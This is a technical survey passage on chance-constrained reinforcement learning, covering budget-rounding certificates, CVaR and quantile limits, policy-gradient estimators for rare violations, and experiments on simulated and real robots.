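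They first cut off the endless tail. After H steps the remaining discounted cost is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), and choosing

H = ⌈ log(1/((1 − γ)α)) / (1 − γ) ⌉

keeps it below a small allowance α. (The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down.) They then measure the budget in units of size η. The starting budget is ⌊(d − α)/η⌋ units, and taking action a in state s at step h uses up

wₕ(s, a) = ⌈ γʰ c(s, a)/η ⌉

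units. For a given policy π, let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget runs out by step H, starting from state s at step h with b units left. It satisfies a Bellman recursion,

q(s, b, h) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − wₕ(s, a), h + 1),  with a = πₕ(s, b),

which starts at step H from the value 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise.

All the rounding is conservative. If the rounded budget never runs out, the true cost of the first H steps is at most d − α and the tail adds at most α, so the total is at most d. Every true violation therefore also violates the rounded test, so the true violation probability is at most the one in the table.

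The grid has to be fine because rounding can introduce an error of up to η at each of H steps. With γ = 0.9, a budget of d = 2 and α = η = 0.1, H is 47 and the total rounding error could reach 4.7, more than twice the budget. Lu and Yi's theorem sets α and η to the smaller of ε/8 and (1 − γ)/128, where ε is the acceptable loss of return. Unless ε is very small, this makes both about 0.0008, with H = 95 and 2,561 budget values. The table then has about 243,000 entries for each original state, and the combined error from the cut-off and rounding is at most 0.075.

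### Learning the transition probabilities

To estimate the transition probabilities, Lu and Yi assume a simulator that can start from any state and action. They draw n next states for each state-action pair and record the observed frequencies. They then build a confidence set around each pair's frequencies. The set contains every distribution that could plausibly have produced the sample, including distributions with next states that never appeared in it. The recursion uses the worst distribution in the set at every entry of the table. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the result is an upper bound on the violation probability, which Lu and Yi call a certificate.

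An algorithm that chooses the policy that looks best from many candidates may choose one that looks safe only by luck. The usual protection is to require more confidence for each candidate as the number of candidates grows, and the number of deterministic policies can be exponential. Here the confidence sets describe the environment, so if they contain the true environment, they are valid for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

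With |S| states and |A| actions, the number of samples needed is, up to constants and logarithms,

|S| |A| · ( 1/((1 − γ)³ ε²) + 1/((1 − γ) ρ²) ).

The first term is the amount of data usually needed to estimate returns, and the second is the amount needed to certify safety with a margin ρ. The bound assumes that each state and action has at most a fixed number of possible successors. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 4 million per state and action and the second is 1 million. So the chance constraint adds fairly little to the data requirement until the margin gets very small. The two terms are equal at ρ = 0.005.

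Lu and Yi prove a lower bound of the same form, so no learner can do much better. In the tasks they construct for the safety term, each state has one hidden action that is slightly safer than the others. The chance of failing is of order 1 − γ per step, and a wrong action raises it by an amount of order (1 − γ)ρ. Telling the two probabilities apart takes about 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) samples, and a policy that meets the limit has to choose the hidden action in nearly every state.

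These bounds count samples, not computing time. Lu and Yi assume a planning oracle, a solver that finds a policy within a stated gap of the best one the certificate accepts. They show, again using the knapsack problem, that exact planning for deterministic policies is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and deterministic. If the policy may randomise and the transition probabilities are known, the linear program on states and rounded budgets needs no oracle, but its size grows with the number of budget values.

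Lu and Yi also give a table-free gradient method for policies that randomise. Its guarantee on the return is only local, so they test the finished policy on fresh episodes and accept it if the measured share of violations is at most δ − ρ/2. With ρ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 episodes. If the policy fails, they report the case as unresolved.

### The margin and totals just below the limit

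A finite sample can't distinguish a violation probability of 5% from one of 5.01%. Lu and Yi therefore compare their result only with policies that stay below the limit by a margin ρ. For δ = 5% and ρ = 1%, that means policies whose violation probability in the rounded test is at most 4%. With enough samples, the certificate overstates that probability by at most ρ/4, or 0.25 points, so these policies all pass a test set at 4.25%. The policy that the algorithm returns meets the true 5% limit and earns nearly as much as the best of them. The margin gives up the extra return available between 4% and 5%, which was 0.44 for the delivery robot under its original rule, with the coin.

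Rounding can also make a policy that satisfies the constraint fail the test. Suppose that in the example with d = 2, a policy has a total cost of 1.96 in every episode. It never violates the constraint, but rounding can add as much as 0.075 to the total, so the policy may fail the rounded test every time. More samples don't help, since this can happen even when the transitions are known exactly. A finer grid reduces the rounding error, but halving η doubles the number of budget values.

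Lu and Yi give a condition under which the problem does not arise. Let Δ = α + Hη be the largest possible loss from the cut-off and the rounding. If a policy's true violation probability is at most δ − 2ρ, and its total cost falls between d − Δ and d with probability at most ρ, then its rounded violation probability is at most δ − ρ, so the comparison includes it. Good policies may well break this condition. Cost below the limit carries no penalty, and incurring it often increases reward, so a policy that observes its remaining budget has a strong incentive to use it up.

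### Near misses and large excesses

Because of the same jump at d, a total cost just below d doesn't count as a violation, and a total far above d counts the same as one barely over it. For example, a steady policy and an erratic one might both face a limit of d = 25.

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 95% of episodes | 20 | 0 |
| Total cost in the other 5% | 30 | 410 |
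| Mean total cost | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 5% | 5% |
| Expected excess over 25 | 0.25 | 19.25 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | 30 | 410 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 205 |

The two policies have the same violation probability and the same mean total cost, but they differ in expected excess, E[(C − d)⁺], which is the average amount by which the total exceeds d, counting episodes within the limit as 0. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a specified worst fraction of episodes, can also distinguish them.

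The violation probability is also very sensitive to the choice of d. If the owner lowers the limit from 25 to 19, the steady policy goes from violating it in 5% of episodes to violating it in every episode. If the owner raises the limit to 30, the steady policy never violates it. The erratic policy stays at 5% at all three limits. The expected excess is less sensitive, because moving d by one unit changes it by at most one. For the steady policy, it rises from 0.25 to 1.5 when the limit is lowered to 19 and falls to 0 when the limit is raised to 30. An owner who picked 25 as a round number should check the results at nearby limits.

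*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the chance constraint as a limit on a quantile. For δ = 5%, the 95th percentile of the total cost must be at most d. The two constraints are equivalent, and the quantile also measures how far a policy is from the limit. But it doesn't depend on how large the costs above that percentile are. It is 20 for the steady policy and 0 for the erratic one, so the erratic policy looks safer.

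A limit on CVaR is stricter than the chance constraint. If more than 5% of episodes exceeded d, all of the worst 5% would lie above d and so would their average. Keeping the CVaR of the worst 5% within d therefore keeps the violation probability within 5%. Both policies in the table keep the violation probability within 5% but have a CVaR above d. Jung and colleagues suggest choosing the measure by purpose, with CVaR for an insurer setting a premium and the quantile for a company that has to guarantee an accident probability for a self-driving car.

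Both alternatives can use the remaining budget as well. For the expected excess, the step at which the budget runs out costs the amount of the overshoot, and every later step costs its full c(s, a). The total is (C − d)⁺, so this is again an ordinary constrained MDP. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show how the choice of penalty decides which constraint one is solving. A penalty that has the same total in every violating episode corresponds to a limit on the violation probability, and one that grows with the overshoot corresponds to a limit on the expected excess. (They call the second a CVaR constraint, which is not the usual meaning.) True CVaR takes one more search, as the standard formula shows. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give it as

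CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ },

where η is now a trial limit. For each η, keeping CVaR within d means keeping the expected excess over η within δ(d − η).

In experiments, too, violations can be similarly frequent but differ in severity. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained a simulated robot to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 on the total cost. The robot stayed within the limit in 62% of episodes with four hazards on the map and 63% with sixteen. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 82 with four hazards and 397 with sixteen.

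A policy that exceeds the limit less often can exceed it by more on average. With one hazard, ten of the 100 test episodes exceeded the limit, and their costs averaged 41. With two hazards, only six did, but the reported CVaR of 116 implies that their costs averaged at least 177. Only the two-hazard policy would satisfy a 7% limit on violations. Each setting had only one training run, and the two-hazard policy also failed to do its task, so the comparison shows how the measures differ but doesn't support any conclusion about hazards.

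### What a limit on the mean guarantees

An ordinary constrained MDP gives some protection against large totals. If costs are never negative, each episode with a total of at least d contributes at least d to the average. This gives Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ d) ≤ E[C]/d.

If a policy keeps its mean total cost at or below 25, Markov's inequality implies that at most 10% of episodes cost 250 or more and at most 5% cost 500 or more. The inequality gives no information about the probability of reaching 25 itself, because the bound there is 25/25 = 1. To guarantee that at most 5% of episodes reach 25, the mean would have to stay at or below 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, which would rule out both policies in the table. If each unsafe step costs 1 and d = 1, Markov's inequality is the union bound for unsafe steps.

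How much return the substitution loses depends on the task. Lu and Yi tried it on a simulated power grid with a battery that can charge, discharge or idle. The cost was the overload on the lines, and the total was allowed to exceed 0.3 with a probability of up to 15%. The comparison method limited the mean to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. Even with perfect knowledge of the grid, its best return was 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the best deterministic policy under the chance constraint, a loss of 0.2%. The methods differed more in how much data they needed. With 5,000 samples per state and action, Lu and Yi's algorithm found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials, while the comparison method still returned no policy with 10,000.

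Knowing the variance σ² as well as the mean μ allows a sharper bound. Cantelli's inequality states that, for μ below d,

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

In the table above, both policies have a 5% probability of violation. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 82% for both, while Cantelli's gives 19% for the steady policy and 99.7% for the erratic one. Cantelli's bound therefore penalises severity, even though it bounds a probability.

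Tangri and Calliess trained policies with this bound on three tasks, tolerating a 2% probability of violation. The violation rates were 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, averaged over 30 runs. The caution greatly reduced the return on the first task, where a simulated four-legged robot has to run on a limited battery. The return was 81, compared with 203 for a method that used the indicator but exceeded the 2% limit, with a violation rate of 3.0%. They also warn against assuming that total cost follows a normal distribution. On the same task, the limit on total cost was typically about six standard deviations above the mean, so a normal distribution would predict about one violation in a billion episodes, but the measured rate was two million times higher.

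### Tail costs on Safety-Gymnasium

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost of a step is the number of kinds of violation that occur in it. The limit is d = 25, and all five algorithms try to keep the mean cost within it. Three add a Lagrange multiplier ("Lag") to a general-purpose method, and the other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the constraint into each policy update. Tetteh and Fleming tested each trained policy on 100 episodes of three navigation tasks.

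The last column follows from the two before it, since the mean is one tenth of the CVaR plus nine tenths of the average over the remaining episodes.

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Mean of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
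| PPO-Lag | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lag | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The cost of the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. This is a measure of CVaR, which does not give the probability of exceeding the limit. A CVaR of 25 or less would have shown that at most 10% of episodes exceed the limit, but a higher CVaR can occur with very few violations, as the task with two hazards showed.

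Eight of the nine rows also break the limit on the mean. In seven of these, the average cost is above 25 even without the worst 10% of episodes. Only CPO on PointGoal1 combines a mean within the limit with a high-cost tail, and its worst 10% of episodes account for about 73% of the total cost. The table is therefore strong evidence that these algorithms often fail to keep the mean within the limit, but weaker evidence about how high the tail costs are when they do.

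Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce the tail of the cost distribution in 38 further training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Some runs adjusted the multiplier based on the worst recent episodes, and others predicted the distribution of future cost for each state and action. Four runs added the remaining budget to the state and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out. Of the 17 PointGoal1 policies with full measurements after training, including one trained without a constraint, none had a CVaR within 25. As the constraints got stronger, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. Including the remaining budget in the state makes it possible to express the constraint correctly, but a learning algorithm can still fail to find a policy that meets it.

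The results were different on locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit and each step above the limit costs 1. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm, which penalises the predicted tail of the cost and explores optimistically, kept the CVaR within 25 in every run on three of the four tasks and in four of five runs on the last. On HalfCheetah, its CVaR was 0 with a return of 2,868, while SAC-Lag had a CVaR of 597. A variant that penalised the mean cost was just as safe on the two tasks where they tested it. On those tasks, SAC-Lag also reached a safe tail when they trained it once with a mean limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25. Markov's inequality doesn't guarantee this result, because a mean of 5 still allows a CVaR of 50 for the worst tenth.

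The difference may come from how often an episode can be both safe and successful. In 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, every episode stayed within the limit and returns remained high. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and successful. In locomotion, the robot can obey a speed limit by moving a little more slowly, but in navigation, hazards may lie where it needs to go. Tetteh and Fleming suggest a similar explanation for the navigation tasks but could not isolate this cause, because every success was in locomotion and every failure was in navigation.

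## Learning from a cost that arrives at most once per episode

A policy that just meets a 5% limit violates the constraint in one episode out of 20 on average. In that episode, the exact cost is 1 at a single step and 0 elsewhere. For the delivery robot, this means one non-zero cost in about 2,000 steps. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can handle such rare costs because it computes how likely each outcome is. A learning algorithm has only the episodes it has run, so it must infer from a few violations which earlier actions made them more likely.

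### The gradient of the violation probability

To limit violations, policy-gradient methods need ∇P(violation), the vector of derivatives of the violation probability with respect to the policy's parameters θ. An episode e has the probability

p(e) = P(s₁) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where the state includes the violation flag if the policy can see it. The violation probability is the sum of p(e) Z(e) over all possible episodes. Only p(e) depends on θ, and since ∇p = p ∇log p,

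∇P(violation) = Σₑ p(e) Z(e) ∇log p(e) = E[Z S],  with S = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on θ. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing them, by averaging Z S over sampled episodes. S, which statisticians call the score, points in the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely.

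In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) used a recursion over the steps to derive such a formula for the probability of staying safe. They believed it was the first explicit one, but Mestres and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1990 paper by Glynn. Mestres and colleagues apply the identity to any bounded function of the whole trajectory, which covers both the episode indicator and limits on accumulated cost.

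### Learning from safe episodes or from unsafe ones

The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 for every θ, so E[S] = 0. The gradient of the probability of safety therefore has two equivalent forms:

E[(1 − Z) S] = −E[Z S].

An estimator built on the left side uses only safe episodes and makes their actions more likely, while one built on the right side uses only unsafe episodes and makes their actions less likely. Their means are equal, so their variances differ only through the second moments, E[(1 − Z)|S|²] and E[Z|S|²]. If the size of the score is independent of the outcome, the ratio of the first to the second is (1 − δ)/δ, or 19 to 1 at δ = 5%. The safe-episode estimator is noisier because it sums many score vectors that nearly cancel.

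Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from 1 − Z turns the estimator (1 − Z) S into (1 − Z − b) S, which is −Z S when b = 1. The mean is the same for every b because E[S] = 0. Under the same independence assumption, the best constant is b = 0.95, but it reduces the second moment by only 5% compared with b = 1.

For the delivery robot, let a single parameter θ set the probability of taking the short route, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At p = 4/9, where 5% of deliveries contain a violation, the score is 5/9 for the short route and −4/9 for the long one. Estimating the gradient to a standard error of 10% takes about 46,900 deliveries with the safe-episode estimator and 2,900 with the unsafe-episode estimator. The ratio is 16 instead of 19 because violations happen mostly on the short route, where the score is larger in magnitude.

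The choice of estimator matters more as violations get rarer. If both routes were 50 times safer, so that one delivery in a thousand contained a violation, the unsafe-episode estimator would need about 150,000 deliveries and the safe-episode estimator about 125 million.

### SPG-REINFORCE and SPG-Actor-Critic

In their later paper, Chen and colleagues compare two estimators of this gradient. One of them, SPG-REINFORCE (SPG stands for "safe policy gradient"), is the safe-episode estimator without a baseline, so the safety part of the update is zero after any episode with a violation. They contrast this with the usual gradient for reward, which weights each action only by the rewards that follow it. For safety the whole episode counts, so an unsafe second step removes the contribution of every later action. This estimator suits a policy that nearly always fails, because safe episodes are then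 rare and informative, but it is a poor choice when the probability of violation is close to a 5% limit.

SPG-Actor-Critic splits the event "the whole episode is safe" at step t into a safe past and a safe future. Let q(s, a) be the probability that all later steps are safe if the agent takes action a in state s. Then

∇P(safe) = E[ Σₜ 1{safe up to step t} q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

A learned estimate of q is a safety critic, and the policy is the actor. When an episode fails at step 60, its first 59 steps now contribute to learning.

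Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that compares the variance of the multipliers alone, summed over the steps, and leaves out the score. They therefore describe the lower variance of the full estimator as only an intuition. Averaging over the future does reduce the variance of a single step's term, even with the score included. But the variance of the sum also depends on how the terms at different steps correlate, which the theorem doesn't establish.

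The robot's single choice of route shows how much each idea contributes. The critic's values for this choice are exact, at 0.90 for the short route and 0.99 for the long one.

| What multiplies the score | Its values | Deliveries for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| "The episode was safe" (SPG-REINFORCE) | 1 or 0 | 46,900 |
| Critic (SPG-Actor-Critic) | 0.90 or 0.99 | 44,200 |
| "The episode was unsafe", with a minus sign | −1 or 0 | 2,900 |
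| "The episode was safe", minus the best constant | 0.06 or −0.94 | 2,720 |
| Critic, minus the average safety of 0.95 | −0.05 or 0.04 | 5 |

A critic without a baseline hardly helps, because its values are all close to 1. With a baseline, the only remaining noise comes from the robot's choice of route, and five deliveries are enough. Proposition 1 of Mestres and colleagues allows the baseline to depend on anything that happened before the action.

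The figure of five leaves out the deliveries needed to learn the critic. At these route frequencies, estimating the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 to within 10% takes 2,720 deliveries, exactly as many as the best constant baseline needs without a critic. A critic adds no information about the crowd. It helps when the learner can reuse it, because the risk on each route stays the same while the policy changes, or because similar states carry similar risks.

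Chen and colleagues compared the estimators on their navigation map with five obstacles. They ran each one five times for 250,000 episodes, with a target of 95% safe episodes. With both estimators, the running average of safety approached 95% and the return settled at about −2 per step. With SPG-Actor-Critic, safety and the Lagrange multiplier settled faster and varied less between runs.

The critic in this test estimated the probability of staying safe as an S-shaped function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, so training had to find only two parameters, the steepness and position of the curve. (The distance must be measured after the move, since a multiplier that is the same for every action is only a baseline and contributes nothing on average.) The designers thus supplied the obstacle locations and the knowledge that distance mattered. The experiment shows that a good critic helps,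 but it is weak evidence that a neural network could learn one from rare violations.

### How a critic learns from rare violations

The probability of staying safe obeys a recursion:

q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) (1 − I(s′)) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) q(s′, a′).

A learner can move its estimate for each step towards (1 − I(sₜ₊₁)) q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), which uses only the next state and action it observed. When the robot first enters the crowd at step 60, only the estimate for step 59 falls. The estimate for step 58 falls the next time an episode passes through the same place, so the effect of the violation moves back one step per visit. Chen and colleagues instead fit the critic to whether the rest of the episode was safe. The outcome then affects the estimates for all earlier steps at once, but every target is either 0 or 1, so the estimates are noisier.

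Either way, violations are scarce in the data. Suppose a network trains on batches of 256 steps drawn at random from the robot's deliveries. If 5% of deliveries include a violation, about 88% of the batches contain no charge at all. Learning the correct risks also reduces the network's loss very little. Its mean squared error is 0.0475 if it predicts a safety probability of 0.95 for every delivery, and 0.0455 if it predicts the correct value for each route. The difference between the routes is all the robot needs to learn, but it accounts for only 4% of the loss that the network minimises.

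### The effect on the Lagrange multiplier

The multiplier λ has to be learned from the same rare events. Chen and colleagues update it after each episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Z − δ)),

with a small step size η. At δ = 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and a safe episode lowers it by 0.05η, so one violation outweighs 19 safe episodes. The two balance when exactly 5% of episodes contain a violation.

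If λ overshoots, it recovers slowly. In the navigation experiment η was 0.002, so a violation raised λ by 0.0019 and a safe episode lowered it by 0.0001. Going from 20 down to 10 would take 100,000 safe episodes in a row, two fifths of the run. The running average of λ settled near 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and near 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic. The problem was the same for both methods, and it has one optimal multiplier if the policies reach the same optimum. The gap may come from slow recovery after an early overshoot, errors in the critic or different final policies.

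A larger step size speeds up the recovery but makes λ jump more after each violation. Updating after a batch of episodes reduces the jumps, but only partly. If a policy is exactly at the 5% limit, a batch of 20 episodes contains no violation 36% of the time and at least two violations 26% of the time. The measured rate can therefore be zero, or 10% or more, without any change in the policy.

Chen and colleagues prove that the policies produced during training are, on average in the long run, safe with probability at least 1 − δ. By their argument, the average violation rate over k episodes exceeds δ by at most λ/(ηk), where λ is the final multiplier. For λ = 20 after 250,000 episodes, this bound is 4 percentage points. The theorem covers the average over all the policies, not the last one, so the guarantee applies to a deployed policy only if it is picked at random from all of them. The theorem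 also assumes that the policy nearly maximises the Lagrangian before each update of λ, but the version in the experiments takes a single gradient step.

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, set the weight from the learner's confidence. They begin with a uniform prior over the probability of a safe episode. After x safe and y unsafe episodes, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and y + 1. The confidence c is the posterior probability that safety meets the requirement. If the owner demands a confidence of c*, the return gets the weight

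max(0, c − c*) / (1 − c*),

and the cost gets the rest. With a required safety of 85% and c* = 98%, for example, 120 violations in 1,000 episodes give a confidence of about 99.6% and a weight on return of about 0.8. One more violation lowers this weight by only about 0.05.

They tested the rule on an agent that follows a randomly moving particle as closely as possible and may come too close only once in 50 steps. For comparison, they also tested a version that set the weight from the share of safe episodes in the latest batch of 20. That version was safer than required and earned less return, probably because a batch of 20 contains three or more violations about 60% of the time when the true rate is 15%, and each such batch sets the weight on return to zero.

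The drawback of this steadiness is that episodes from old policies still affect the confidence, because the counts run over the whole of training. Safe episodes early in training can therefore offset later violations. The agent in this task started out mostly safe, and Belzner and Wirsing note that their method may still end with a policy that violates the requirement.

### Safe updates on a humanoid and a drone

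Mestres and colleagues do without a multiplier that carries over between updates. Let V be the amount by which the constraint exceeds its limit, so V = P(violation) − δ for the chance constraint. At each update they choose the direction ξ closest to the one that most improves the return, among those that satisfy

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. If V is positive, ξ has to reduce it. If V is negative, ξ may use up some of the slack. The method needs estimates of V and ∇V from fresh episodes each time, and an error in either directly affects the step.

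Their theorem says how many episodes are enough. If the estimate from each episode lies between −B and B, the requirement for V alone is

N ≥ 2B² log(4/ν) / ε²,

where ε is the permitted error and ν the probability that an update exceeds it. With B = 1 and ε = ν = 0.01, this comes to about 120,000 episodes per update. The 1% covers errors in both V and ∇V, and for V alone about 106,000 episodes suffice.

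These figures are pessimistic, since the proof uses only the range of the estimates. An indicator that equals 1 in 5% of episodes varies much less than its range allows, and under the normal approximation, about 3,200 episodes are enough for the same accuracy. The corresponding requirement for ∇V is a more serious obstacle, since it grows with the number of policy parameters. The squatting policy has about 164,000 connections between its hidden layers alone. If each component of the gradient estimate also lies between −1 and 1, the formula requires about 59 billion episodes per update.

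An update for squatting used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, about as many steps as in 200 full episodes. Each robot's 24 steps covered less than half a second of a ten-second episode. The cost estimate stops at the end of that segment, so the estimate for an action never includes the cost of a fall that the action causes a second later.

Mestres and colleagues suggest that the exact indicator may have stalled learning because it is so sparse. There may be a simpler reason early in training. A humanoid that can't yet balance breaks the rule in nearly every episode, and if Z is always 1, the learner has no safe episodes to compare with the unsafe ones. The smoothed step cost that they used instead is still 1 − δ/T in an unsafe state, but in a safe state it is

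(δ/T)(e^(−h) − 1),

where h ≥ 0 grows with the distance from danger.

The cost is close to −δ/T far from danger and rises to 0 at the boundary. A robot that spends a whole episode at the boundary without crossing it uses up the entire allowance. This gradual rise gives the learner a signal even in safe episodes, but it makes the constraint stricter than one that only counts unsafe steps.

They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl. When squatting, for example, it had to keep the base of its body at least 0.4 metres above the ground. Each method had five training runs. On all three tasks, the method had violations in a smaller share of episodes than plain PPO, which was trained on the same reward but ignores the rule. The squatting task gives a more informative comparison, in which the method was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and was safer than PPO with a Lagrange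 multiplier at a very similar reward.

A small Crazyflie drone had to reach changing targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. Plain PPO with penalties for unsafe behaviour gained return by being less safe, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The constrained method kept violations low throughout training and achieved a comparable task return. Both robots then ran the policies in the real world without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles.

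The paper states that its theory doesn't cover these experiments. The number of episodes and the step sizes don't meet the theorems' conditions, nobody has tight bounds on the bias of the PPO-style estimates, and the height limit for crawling changed during training. For the humanoid, with α = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a step size of 0.5, the theorem guarantees that an initial excess shrinks by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁵ per update, which is a reduction of only 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates for squatting, even with perfect estimates. The experiments are good evidence that the method works on real robots, but they test neither its guarantee nor learning from the exact indicator.

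### Denser signals and the bias they add

Belzner and Wirsing gave an early argument for counting unsafe steps, which they call a "more fine-grained learning signal" than a binary one. Counting ranks the episodes that contain violations, though it doesn't increase the number of episodes with a signal. The ranking helps most at the start of training, when every episode contains a violation but one with 20 unsafe steps is still better than one with 80. Near a 5% limit it helps much less, and counting biases the policy towards making violations short rather than rare. Belzner and Wirsing limit the harm by using the count only to improve the policy. They base their confidence on whether each episode had any violation, so the limit still applies to the probability of a violation.

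Importance sampling uses a riskier policy in training so that violations are more frequent, then weights each episode by its probability under the real policy divided by its probability under the riskier one. The weighting adds no bias. If the delivery robot takes the short route in 76% of its training deliveries instead of 44%, the unsafe-episode estimator needs about 2,040 deliveries instead of 2,900. The gain is modest because the robot can't control the crowd, though a simulator could make the crowd denser and correct for that as well. Over long episodes, the weights can become very large. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to a weight of almost 14,000, and a single such episode can dominate the estimate. Capping the weights reduces this noise but underestimates the risk.

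*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) moves the cost to earlier steps without changing the episode's total. The method learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes in which a supervisor stopped the agent at the first violation. A recurrent network predicts from the first t steps whether the episode will end in a violation, and the cost of step t is the change in that prediction. The last step also gets whatever is needed to make the total equal to Z.

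Suppose the prediction is 0.1 when the robot enters the yard and 0.6 when people close in, and then a violation occurs. The costs are the changes in the prediction, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If the people disperse instead, the costs are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.6, which add up to 0. The intermediate predictions cancel in the sum, as the intermediate values of the violation flag did, so the total is correct even if the predictions are inaccurate. The set of permitted policies and the Lagrangian therefore stay the same, while the critic's task becomes easier.

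The equivalence holds for undiscounted totals, but the training target in the paper discounts future values. Discounting does no harm if the predictions are exact for the policy that produced the data, because every change after the first step then averages to zero. But once the policy learns, it behaves differently from the one that produced the data, and the discounted total can be wrong.

Another weakness is that the network learns what tends to precede violations, which, as Gelo and colleagues acknowledge, identifies risky situations but not necessarily the actions that caused the harm. In a simulated driving task and a robot-arm task, they report roughly five times fewer violations without a statistically significant loss of return. They tried five cost limits for each method and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so the results don't show whether the method can meet a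 tolerance an owner chose in advance.

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, also start from a verdict on a whole trajectory, but the learner knows neither the cost nor its limit. A network predicts the probability that a trajectory is acceptable as a product of factors between 0 and 1, one per step. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, which turns the product into a sum. To make at least a share 1 − δ of trajectories acceptable, they require

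E[total cost] ≤ −log(1 − δ).

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so this limit implies the intended one if the network's predictions are accurate.

This approach is conservative, and an accurate network can make it severely so. Low and colleagues cap the cost of a step at 7. If the network assigns the full cost to a single step of each violating trajectory, that trajectory has a total cost of 7 and an acceptable one has a cost of zero. For δ = 5%, the limit on expected cost is 0.051, which permits violations in only 0.7% of episodes. The delivery robot couldn't meet this limit even on the long route. Low and colleagues expect the gap to shrink during training as the predictions vary less. But accurate predictions vary as much as the outcomes, so the gap closes only if nearly all trajectories have the same outcome.

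On eight simulated tasks in the paper's main comparison, the mean true cost was between 11 and 24, within the limit of 25. On every task, the method needed fewer labelled trajectories than a simpler method that was also given neither the cost nor the limit. On one driving task, for example, it needed about 4,000 instead of 12,000. The target was for 90% of trajectories to be acceptable, but the main results give the mean cost and not the share of trajectories above 25, so they don't show whether the policies met that target.

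## Choosing the tolerated probability

We have so far taken the owner's tolerance of 5% as given, but someone has to choose it. A curve showing the best achievable return for each value of δ makes the choice easier.

### The price of a stricter limit

For the delivery robot with two routes and a coin, the curve starts at δ = 1% with an expected return of 6. It rises in a straight line to 10 at δ = 10%, then stays flat. The slope of the line is the multiplier, λ ≈ 44.4, or 0.44 per percentage point.

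If the robot must always take the same route, the curve is a step. The return is 6 for every limit from 1% to just below 10%, and it jumps to 10 when the limit reaches 10%. Relaxing the limit from 2% to 9% therefore doesn't change the return, while relaxing it from 9.9% to 10% raises the return by 4.

The narrow passage, which has a return of 9 and a violation in 4% of episodes, adds a bend at 4% to the curve of best return against tolerated probability. If a coin flip can choose between policies, the best return now rises by 1 per percentage point between 1% and 4%, but by only 0.17 per point between 4% and 10%. At the bend, every multiplier λ from 16.7 to 100 is optimal, so an algorithm that reports a single λ there could misstate how much the return would change if the limit were raised or lowered.

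An owner who can put a value on a violation can read the best δ off the curve. Suppose a violation does as much harm as losing 50 units of return. Up to 4%, each additional violation adds 100 units, which outweighs the harm. Beyond 4% it adds only 16.7, so the owner should choose 4%, where the curve bends. Without the passage, each additional violation between 1% and 10% adds 44.4 units, so this owner should choose 1%, while one who valued a violation at 40 should choose 10%. A limit of 5% then makes sense only if something else, such as a contract, requires it.

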